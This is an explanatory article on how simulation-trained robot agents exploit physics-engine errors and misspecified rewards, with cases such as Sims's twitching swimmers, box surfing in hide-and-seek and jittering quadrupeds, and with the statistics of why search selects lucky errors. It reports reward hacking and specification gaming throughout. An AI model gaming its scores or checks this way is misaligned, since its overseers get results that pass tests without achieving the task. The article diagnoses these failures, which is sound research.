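# Discoveries about a simulator versus discoveries about the world in simulation-trained agents

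## What is a simulator, and what counts as a discovery made in one?

A simulator is a program that computes the next state of a modelled system from its present state and the action an agent takes. Engineers use simulators to train the software that controls walking robots, robot hands and drones, because a computer can simulate years of practice in a short time and a simulated fall breaks nothing. Agents trained this way often develop behaviour that nobody designed. Some of this behaviour works just as well on the physical machine, but some works only because the simulator's physics is wrong, and the two kinds can look alike on a screen. When behaviour depends on such an error, the agent has discovered something about the simulator rather than about walking or grasping.

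### The simulator as a function

Let $s_t$ be the state of the modelled system at time $t$. For a legged robot, that means the position and speed of every joint and of the body as a whole. Let $a_t$ be the agent's action, such as a set of motor commands. The simulator is then a function:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t)$$

The target system is the real thing that the simulator represents, such as one particular robot in one particular room. It too moves from state to state, by a rule $f_{\text{real}}$ that nobody can write down in full. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a simulation as an approximation of both that rule and the robot's sensors.

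An agent acts through a policy: the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The policy takes in the simulated sensor readings and outputs an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a reward function attaches a number to the result. Over many steps the rewards add up to a score,

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

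where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The same policy running on the target system earns another score, $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. The difference between the two is the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues are stricter with the term: they keep it for the mismatch between the two environments and call the difference in scores the performance gap. They also point out that the mismatch never disappears and does not have to, because a policy can be robust to the differences that remain.

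### One time step of a physics engine

A physics engine is a simulator of moving bodies, with their joints, contacts and friction. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, break each of its time steps into three problems: finding which bodies touch, computing the forces between them, and moving everything forward in time. The order of work in MuJoCo, an engine that many robotics researchers use, is typical. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its manual on the underlying mathematics, lays it out. The engine works out from the joint angles where each body part is, then checks which shapes are in contact. It adds up the forces it can compute directly, such as gravity, motors and springs. Then it solves for the contact forces, which keep bodies from sinking into each other and supply friction. The accelerations follow from

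$$M\dot{v} = \tau - c + f$$

Here $M$ is the inertia of the jointed body, $v$ is its joint velocities, $\tau$ is the motor and other applied forces, $c$ is the combined effect of gravity and rotation, and $f$ is the effect of contact forces at the joints. Finally, the engine multiplies the acceleration by a short time step $h$, typically two to four thousandths of a second, and adds the result to the old velocity. It then multiplies the new velocity by $h$ and adds that to the old position.

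Simulators use approximations at every stage. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces any mesh with its convex hull, the tightest shape around it that has no hollows, so a bowl behaves as if it were filled in unless the modeller first cuts it into convex pieces. The MuJoCo manual calls the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. A step that is too long makes the simulation unstable, and some methods of computing the next step can give a fast-spinning body energy that has no physical source.

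Contact is the hardest part to simulate. Rigid bodies that touch obey three laws: surfaces can push but not pull, and only while they touch; friction cannot exceed a fixed fraction of the pressing force; and sliding friction opposes the sliding. Satisfying all three together is a hard numerical problem, so most engines relax at least one, as Le Lidec and colleagues show. Engines such as ODE and Bullet have approximated the round cone of possible friction forces with a four-sided pyramid, which makes friction depend on the direction of the slide. MuJoCo's method allows a surface to push on a sliding body shortly before they touch. The gap between them equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, which is one millimetre for a time step of two milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of one metre per second. Le Lidec and colleagues also object that MuJoCo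 softens contacts by an amount that has no physical justification and is chosen to make the equations easier to solve. MuJoCo's manual justifies the softening on the grounds that real materials also give way under load and that hard-contact models are approximations too.

How far a loaded foot sinks into the simulated floor therefore depends on a setting that someone chose. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, makes this point about engines with softened contacts, and cites a drop test with the humanoid Atlas in which bodies in MuJoCo overlapped by tens of millimetres. It also quotes an older comparison, which found that engines run with time steps too large for stability "effectively simulate a different physics model which can no longer hold the object".

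Simulators leave out other physics altogether. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, heat, play in the gears, robot limbs that bend and vibrate, motors that respond late, and batteries whose voltage sags under load. Engineers omit much of this because it is hard to model or slow to compute. In tests of the surgical simulator *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), one graphics processor ran a simple rigid-body task at 2.03 million steps a second and a task with a soft object at 8,860. Small errors also compound. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of embodied systems, the mismatch between model and machine grows the further ahead the model predicts, especially during impacts and slipping.

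### Why agents train there anyway

Most training uses reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Evolutionary search starts with a population of random designs or controllers, scores them, and replaces the worst with altered or recombined copies of the best. Both need a huge number of trials. Le Lidec and colleagues say reinforcement learning needs billions of calls to the simulator, or days or years of simulated time.

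The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Isaac Lab* (2025), the report on its training software, that data from real robots is slow and expensive to collect, and that some of the most useful cases, such as high-speed collisions, endanger equipment and people. To train a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, the software ran 16,384 copies of the scene on eight graphics processors, for a total of more than 1.6 million steps a second. If the arm made fifty decisions per second, that would be almost nine hours of practice every second, which no physical robot could supply.

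In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, then ran them on the physical robots. Their reward function had fewer than ten terms. It rewarded matching a commanded speed and staying upright, and penalized crossed feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands. They describe the usual cycle of training a policy in simulation, testing it on hardware, finding a mismatch, correcting the simulator and training again. Until the hardware test in each round, the search is guided only by $f_{\text{sim}}$, so it keeps whatever scores well there, for whatever reason.

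### Four outcomes for a walking robot

A hypothetical four-legged robot the size of a large dog has to cross the concrete floor of a warehouse. Its engineers reward it for forward speed and train it in a physics engine that treats its legs as perfectly rigid.

Suppose the robot learns to crouch slightly before each stride and push off with both hind legs together. Nobody programmed this bounding gait. It depends on gravity, the weight of the trunk and the strength of the motors. The engine has all of these about right, so the strategy also works in the target system, where the physical robot bounds across the warehouse.

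Another training run might instead produce a robot that stamps one foot at a particular angle, so that the foot ends up well inside the floor within a single time step. The engine corrects the overlap by pushing the foot out, which adds energy with no physical source and shoots the robot forward. On real concrete, the same stamp would only jar the leg. This behaviour is an exploit, meaning that it succeeds only because of a feature of the simulator that the target system lacks.

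Suppose the engineers change the reward to the forward speed of the camera on the robot's head, averaged over two seconds. The robot rears up and topples onto its face, which moves the camera very fast. The simulated physics is correct, and a real robot would topple just as quickly and get the same reward. But the reward is misspecified, meaning that an agent can maximise it without doing the intended task.

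The last case does not show up in the training log. A real robot's legs flex, so by hopping at the right rhythm it could store energy in the bend of its legs and get it back at push-off, and this might be the best gait available to it. In the simulator the legs are rigid, so hopping at that rhythm earns no extra reward, and the search passes it over however long training runs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal version of part of this scheme. For a fixed task and a fixed set of policies, two models of how the world moves are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

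$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The paper uses Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which is the same reversal with the physics held fixed and two reward functions instead of two models. If $\pi$ is the stamp and $\pi'$ is the springy hop, a single reversal covers both the exploit and the missed strategy, because the search moves towards the stamp and away from the hop. The definition is broader than the everyday notion of an exploit, since two gaits can swap places in the ranking even when both cross the real warehouse perfectly well.

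People often sort such cases by how they would be fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unintended solutions found by AI systems, separates cases that need a new reward from those that need repairs to the environment. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and environment specify the task together. In the case of the stamping robot, a penalty for hard footfalls would probably stop the stamping without correcting the error in the simulated floor.

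### Correcting the suspect feature

A more direct way to sort the cases is a counterfactual test, in which we correct only the suspect feature of the simulator and see whether the strategy survives. The bounding gait survives a better model of the floor, but the stamp does not. The topple survives any correction to the physics but disappears when the reward changes. The springy hop appears only after the engineers give the simulated legs some flex and retrain.

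*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on robot benchmarks. In one task, a policy called LingBot-VA has to put a can in a basket. In one episode it placed the can correctly and let go, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one time step and the can flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can overlapped the basket wall when the two were not touching. The researchers replayed the recorded motor commands exactly and changed only how fast the engine could push the can out of an overlap. With that speed limited, 18 of LingBot-VA's 23 failures in 90 episodes became successes. As with the missed hop, the simulator's error had made a sound action fail. The same procedure would also reveal a policy that succeeded only by exploiting such an error.

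Such a test can also mislead, as their results show. A replay holds the actions fixed, so the policy cannot react to the corrected physics. The policy can react in fresh runs, but those episodes no longer match the originals one to one. When Zhou and colleagues kept the speed limit on throughout fresh runs of another basket task, success fell from 87.5% to 50%, presumably because the limit disturbed contacts that the task needs. Changing the physics is a fair test of a strategy only if the change brings the simulator closer to the target system.

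Another choice is whether to allow retraining. On a floor with corrected friction, the bounding gait might stumble at first because its timing is off, then recover after a little more practice. More practice would not bring back the stamp. The strategy has to survive the correction, but the exact network may need retuning.

The test also requires engineers to suspect a specific fault, so they can't run it if they haven't noticed the one in the floor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the methods, says that a policy doing something physically impossible is a sign of a simulator bug. It also advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward, which would reveal that the robot was toppling.

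### Whether it is new, and what it is about

None of this settles whether a strategy is new. The bounding gait is old news to anyone who has watched a greyhound, and it is still a fact about legged bodies. The stamp may be something no one has ever seen, and it is a fact about a piece of collision software. (In chess or formal proof, where the rules in the computer are the domain itself, there is no second thing for a discovery to be about.)

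*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, in groups that do not correspond to the two questions. Its groups include solutions that converged on those already found in nature, cases in which evolution exposed unknown bugs, and results that exceeded the experimenter's expectations. Whether a result belongs in the third group depends on what the experimenter expected, and an exploit can be as surprising as a good gait.

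A new fact about a simulator can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying cans to a fixed numerical threshold in PhysX 5.3.1, below which the engine mishandles the small triangles of a thin wall. When they reran the collision routine on the recorded positions of 20 false contacts, using the smaller threshold from version 5.4.0, all 20 contacts disappeared.

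## How do agents exploit errors in simulated physics?

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used evolutionary search to breed virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He scored several hundred at a time on how well they swam in simulated water or walked and jumped on simulated land. His short film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows the successes, and his outtake reel, "Virtual Creature Bloopers", shows creatures that scored well in unintended ways. Some of Sims's creatures succeeded only because of errors in the simulated physics, and later agents have found similar tricks in much better simulators.

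### Energy from the time step

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that when Sims first rewarded creatures for swimming, some twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to step a motion forward in time, and its errors added up when movements were fast.

Euler's method takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step and treats both as constant until the end of it. The effect is easiest to see in a body part that swings back and forth like a mass on a spring. Let $x$ be its displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, so one step of length $h$ gives

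$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy of the swing, per unit of mass, is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 x^2$, and on a real frictionless spring it stays constant. Under Euler's method it becomes

$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

When we multiply out the brackets, the two terms containing $x_n v_n$ cancel. The remaining terms are squares, which cannot be negative, so every step adds energy whichever way the part is moving. *Symplectic integration methods* (Roussel, 2019) derives the same factor. We can also see the energy gain on a graph of $v$ against $\omega x$, where the true motion follows a circle, while each Euler step follows the tangent and ends outside the circle.

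The error looks harmless for slow movements. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains 0.4% in energy per step, or about 4% in a tenth of a second. A part that swings ten times a second gains 39% per step, so its energy grows about 28-fold in the same time. Shortening the step to 0.001 seconds reduces the error, but the fast swing still gains 48% in a tenth of a second. Durham University's *Harmonic motion* plots a one-metre pendulum with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 seconds and notes that the false energy always shows up if the pendulum runs long enough.

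A swimmer also loses energy to the water, which helps to explain why the creatures twitched instead of paddling. Suppose drag adds a term $-cv$ to the acceleration. Working through the same equations shows that the swing grows only if

$$h\omega^2 > c$$

With a step of 0.01 seconds and a drag coefficient of 1 per second, strokes slower than about 1.6 swings a second die away, as they would in real water, and faster ones grow by themselves. Small parts are good for exploiting this error because they are light. Sims also set the strength of each joint by the thicker of the two parts it connected, so a tiny flipper on a large body had a very strong muscle for its weight. These figures are for one mass on a spring. A jointed creature is more complicated, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct any particular swimmer.

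A simple remedy, which Roussel calls the semi-implicit Euler method, is to compute the new position first and then use it to compute the new velocity. The simulated swing then follows a closed curve near the true one instead of spiralling outwards. MuJoCo uses the same principle but computes the velocity first. Sims chose a more accurate method for his published system, which estimates its error and shortens the step when the error grows.

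Agents can also exceed the limits of better simulation methods. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements with forces too great for the engine to resolve at that step, and the errors accumulated until their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had to count the engine's warnings, check for absurd speeds and stop the trial of any creature that exceeded the limits. They found weaknesses in other engines too, and thought an evolutionary search would almost inevitably run into them. Engines have improved a great deal since, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) still lists time-stepping methods and contact solvers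 among the sources of error for two-legged robots.

### Pushing off from inside the floor

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells of simulated material. To save computing time, their simulator chose its time step based on the size of the robot. Robots with many cells got a short step, because the simulator's rule of thumb rated them as less stable, and robots with few cells got a long one. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a force that had no physical source, which made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

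The imaginary stamping robot in the warehouse got its speed from the same kind of push. Cheney's robots went further, because by changing their bodies they also changed the setting that made the push possible. A rough calculation shows what a long step is worth. A cell moving down at speed $v$ can get as deep as $vh$ before the engine next checks for contact. If the engine pushes back like a spring of stiffness $k$, the cell receives up to

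$$\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$$

of energy from a spring that it never had to compress. Doubling the time step quadruples the gain. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule that set the time step.

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which policies exploited contact errors. The paper presents a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot, built as a physical counterpart to the simulated ant that many reinforcement learning researchers use as a test problem, along with a MuJoCo model of the robot. In early experiments, some policies earned high rewards in the simulator by switching the motors rapidly from one extreme to the other. This made the feet jitter and carried the simulated robot forward, but the physical robot could not reproduce the movement.

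MuJoCo's soft contacts are probably part of the reason. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that another four-legged robot's feet slid in MuJoCo under the default contact settings, even when it stood still. Raising one friction setting a hundredfold almost stopped the sliding, but only by giving the feet an unrealistically strong grip. If a foot bearing weight slips a little, a policy can presumably shake it so that the slips add up in one direction.

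To test for the exploit, Lupu and colleagues sent high-frequency motor commands to the simulated robot, then adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until it stopped sliding along the floor. They also slowed the simulated motors with a time constant of 0.12 seconds, because the original controller reacted too sharply to small errors. A lag of that length lets through about 80% of a movement that repeats once a second, but only about 13% of one that repeats ten times a second. It would therefore have weakened the jitter even with the original contact settings. Because the team made both changes, it is unclear how much of the exploit came from the contacts and how much from the motors.

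They later trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres a second, and ran each for ten minutes on the physical robot. The policy that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. That change in order is enough to make the simulator exploitable in the formal sense, even though all ten policies walked in the right direction. The cables may explain some of the change, since the less proficient policies got tangled in them much more often.

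### Bad collisions and bad arithmetic

Some exploits depend on collisions that the software handles wrongly. When Sims rewarded jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in his collision code that threw them into the air. In the video game NERO (2005), players train robots that evolve during play. The designers encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that took them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the game's engine. After the team fixed the bug, the robots walked round the walls.

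NERO's robots had no physical counterpart, so the simulation only had to match the designers' idea of how a wall should behave. Physics errors matter more when navigation agents learn to slide along simulated walls and then have to drive a real robot.

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier when it exploited an arithmetic error in the simulator. An arriving plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. It had to stop the plane without putting too much stress on the plane, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. In its force calculation, numbers too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so controllers that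 braked with enormous force were scored as if they had used none.

Near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately, which suggests that the bug was easy to trigger and that a fair number of barely evolved controllers were already braking hard enough to cause the overflow.

### Laws that nobody put in

An engine can also calculate correctly from an incomplete description of the world. William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms, but an evolutionary search for the arrangement with the lowest total energy placed every atom at the same point.

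Real atoms repel each other strongly when they get too close, but a model that fits the distances at which atoms normally sit may not give a sensible answer at a distance of zero. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* records the argument that followed, in which the physicists asked why the program had violated the laws of physics and Punch's team asked why the physics model did not handle that case. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found excellent energies by breaking a different law.

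One of the best-known exploits in reinforcement learning also relied on a missing physical law. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock objects in place, but they received no direct reward for doing so.

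After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and after about 110 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter.

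Box surfing was possible because of how the researchers had defined movement. An agent's move action applied a force to its own body whether or not it was touching the ground. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it along by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back equally hard. But the force on an agent had no equal and opposite force on any other object, so an agent that held on to the box could carry it along. MuJoCo correctly computed the effect of this force. A vehicle with a propeller could move a box it was sitting on by pushing against the air, so surfing might have been a good strategy if the agents had represented such vehicles.

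The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. Teams shared the work, and teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a hider playing alone, while teams of three locked 36% more. Locking the spare boxes is worth the time only because seekers can surf on them, so this defence also depends on the simulator lacking that physical law, even though it looks more like ordinary prudence than surfing does.

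In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained the humanoid care robot AIREC to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. They had fixed the simulated wheelchair in place so that it couldn't tip over. Some policies learned to push hard on it to help get the person into the seat, which would have tipped a real chair. The researchers then made the chair's collision surfaces in the simulator larger than the real chair. After training with these larger surfaces, the robot no longer touched the physical chair.

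This stopped the behaviour but did not correct the physics, since the simulated chair still could not move. It probably also ruled out light touches that would have been harmless with a real chair. When the researchers replayed trained movements on the physical robot, it moved a 15-kilogram mannequin from the bed to the chair, although some attempts failed.

### When the physics is right and the score is wrong

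Sims's land creatures scored well without exploiting any error in the physics. He measured their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like bodies. Instead, they became tall and stiff, and fell over. Some also somersaulted to get further.

If a rigid tower $H$ metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by about $H/2$, which over ten seconds is an average speed of $H/20$ metres per second. Doubling the tower's height therefore doubles its score, and a real tower would fall just as far. Sims stopped creatures from scoring this way by running each one before the trial with its muscles and ground friction switched off, until its centre of mass settled at a stable low point and it could fall no further.

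Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and some exploited the way he scored them. He first scored the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got towers that did not move. He then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and got a creature with a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole up, fell head first and scored nearly ten times better than earlier jumpers. Some of Taylor and Massey's swimmers gave one thrust and then coasted to a halt, and others started folded up and gained distance by unfolding.

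In the AIREC project, Miller and colleagues rewarded a simpler version of their system for reducing the distance between the load and its destination, and it often threw the load. In two of its five training runs on the hardest task, the robot launched the simulated person overhead and behind itself, and in another it carried the person upside down by the ankles. The researchers made the transport reward depend on keeping the robot's arms close to the body being moved.

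They had another problem with the reward for precise placement, which they originally paid at every time step. The policy rushed to the wheelchair to collect it for longer, and placed the person less precisely. They replaced it with a reward for the change in precision. If $u_t$ is the precision score at step $t$, the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - u_{t-1}) = u_T - u_0$$

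The intermediate scores cancel, so only the final placement counts and arriving early earns nothing extra. The researchers could solve these problems by rewriting the reward, but to address the pushing on the wheelchair, they changed the simulated chair.

Published labels do not always follow this distinction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* lists Punch's carbon atoms under misspecified fitness functions, which makes sense because the energy model was also the score. But real carbon atoms cannot do what the search proposed, so the result is an exploit by the definition used here. The same group includes an evolved lens system with one lens more than 20 metres thick. That design met its formal specification, which failed to require a lens of reasonable size.

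The opposite mismatch occurs in the collection's group of software bugs. A bug in a new version of a simulator disabled a robot arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and it repeated this until it reached the target. The movement would probably work on a physical arm with a dead motor, so it isn't an exploit.

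### What the anecdotes are evidence of

Most of the older cases come from this collection. Its organisers asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. The contributors had worked on the experiments themselves. In some cases, they also corrected the suspected error and saw the behaviour change, as the NERO team did, which is strong evidence that the error was the cause. The stories therefore establish that searches exploit errors in simulated physics, and show how.

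These stories cannot show how often agents exploit simulator errors. Nobody counted the experiments in which agents behaved sensibly, and a call for surprising stories will not bring in many of those. Subtle exploits are also harder to notice, which biases the collection in the other direction. Researchers will tend to investigate a creature that rockets through the water, but they may accept one that swims 5% too fast because of an integration error as a good swimmer. We can't tell from the collection which bias is larger. Its organisers think badly chosen scores are probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people, but this is an expert impression, and they give no count.

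The newer sources also don't give a rate for these exploits. OpenAI wrote in its account of the hide-and-seek project that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Lupu and colleagues saw the jittering policies in early experiments that they did not otherwise report, and they do not say how many policies jittered. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to start with a known number of training runs and check every successful policy, including those that look normal.

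### Exploits as bug reports

The collection calls these cases "unintended debugging". It acknowledges that exploits are often frustrating, but argues that a search can be an efficient way to expose simulator faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Feldt's overflow bug led him to theories about using evolution to test software and refine engineering requirements, work later recognised as an early contribution to search-based software engineering. The Open Ant's high-frequency test also helps expose faults, on a modest scale, since anyone who changes the simulated contacts can rerun it before training a policy.

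A search is a one-sided debugging method, though, because it draws attention to errors that raise the score. An error that makes a good strategy fail, such as the rigid legs that rule out a springy hop, produces no striking behaviour to investigate. The researchers discovered the dead motor in the robot arm partly because evolution was taking five times as long as before, which they could tell only because they had results from the earlier version.

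Someone also has to fix the simulator's errors without knowing how many fixes it will need. The physicists working with Punch ended the collaboration after the second violation. Sims kept fixing errors, and his creatures eventually evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical laws. He considered this a lazy but amusing way to debug a physics model, and doubted that it was the most practical.

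## Why does search tend to find a simulator's errors?

A search can end up with an exploit without any tendency to look for one, because a high simulated score can come from good behaviour or from an error in the candidate's favour. For any policy $\pi$ we can write

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose that the errors average zero over all the policies a search might try, so the simulator is neither generous nor harsh overall. Choosing the highest score still favours policies with positive errors.

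### The best score is usually a lucky one

If ten candidates are equally good in reality and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the highest score will be too high by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the average error in the highest score rises to about 3.2, and with a million, to about 4.9. In each case, the winner's lead over the other candidates comes entirely from the simulator's errors.

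Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. They showed that the chosen option's true value will, on average, fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because an option that is much better than the rest will usually be picked even if its value isn't overestimated. This pattern remained after a 2007 correction to some of the paper's simulated figures.

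Repeated testing removes only some of these errors. If a policy scored well because it started in an easy position, more test runs will average out the luck, but a fault in the contact solver adds the same false bonus to the score in every run.

Reinforcement learning and evolution also don't draw candidates independently, since each new one builds on changes that raised the score. If shaking a foot slightly adds a little false speed and shaking it harder adds more, the search can gradually reach an error that random sampling would almost never find. The figures above therefore illustrate the effect of selection but don't predict the error of a trained policy.

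### How much of the lead is real

Real candidates do differ in quality. Let their true values vary with variance $\sigma_V^2$ and their errors with variance $\sigma_e^2$, both normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other. For a candidate with score $s$, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If the two spreads are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. With both standard deviations set to 1, the averages are:

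| Candidates | Winner's simulated score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same fraction and identifies it as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. In the table, a larger search both widens the reality gap and improves the real robot's performance, so a growing gap does not prove that a policy is getting worse.

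The fraction of the winner's lead that is real depends on how much the candidates differ in true value. Late in training, they may differ so little that most of the variation in their scores is error. If the standard deviation of the true values is a third that of the errors, only a tenth of the lead is real.

Search's tendency to find a simulator's errors may explain why engineers find it hard to pick a policy once the training reward has levelled off. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ranked 13 such policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid by how well they stepped in place on the physical robot. The ranking by training reward correlated negatively with this real-world ranking. Scores from a separate test in MuJoCo did slightly better, with a rank correlation below 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their own method, which scores each policy on a pessimistic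 reweighting of its simulated states, reached 0.55 at its best setting. With 13 policies, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these figures are only weak evidence. In another test, with five policies on rough ground, the simulated and real rankings matched perfectly under one reward but had a correlation of −0.3 under a reward for stability alone.

*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a humanoid to balance on one leg. Training reward levelled off and was essentially uncorrelated with success on a separate simulated benchmark. Success on that benchmark differed widely between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), and the best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

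### Rare errors that are very large

Normally distributed errors do limited harm because extreme ones are rare, but a bug that gives away free energy can produce a very large error. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug worth 20 extra points, with everything else as in the table. A search over 100 candidates will almost certainly miss the bug, and its winner will have an average true value of about 1.8. A search over 100,000 will include about ten candidates that trigger the bug, and one of them will win. The winner's true value will average only about 1.1, compared with 3.1 without the bug, because the search is in effect choosing the best of ten candidates.

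The general condition concerns the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems about a score that is the sum of a true value $V$ and an independent error $X$. In the first, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then

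$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The first theorem means that as we demand an ever higher score, the candidates that reach it are on average no better than candidates picked at random. An extremely high score requires either a huge error or an extraordinary candidate, and the huge error is far more likely. The second theorem assumes that the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and that the true value has no upper limit. The expected true value then rises without limit as the required score goes up.

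El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how the true value of the selected candidate changes as selection gets stricter, when true values lie between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the true value improves up to a plateau, but with power-law errors it rises at first, then falls back to that of an unselected candidate. They suggest that even if score and true value have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Any serious search is far stricter than that, although the warning applies only to errors with such heavy tails.

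With heavy-tailed errors, the largest error also keeps growing as the search expands. For a Pareto distribution, a standard power law with exponent $\alpha$, *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical largest of $K$ draws grows in proportion to $K^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$, going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the largest error ten times bigger, whereas with normal errors it makes the largest error only half again as big.

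Some physics errors probably do have heavy tails. For example, Euler's method multiplies the energy of a swing by $(1 + h^2\omega^2)^n$ over $n$ steps. If the candidates' swing frequencies $\omega$ follow a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, their energy gains after two or more steps are heavy-tailed.

Whether that matters depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. A robot rewarded for matching a commanded speed gains nothing by moving ten times as fast, whereas Sims's creatures earned more the faster they went. Taylor and Massey also excluded the most extreme results by stopping any creature that reached an absurd speed. A robot could still exploit the simulator under a bounded reward, for example by jittering along at exactly the commanded speed.

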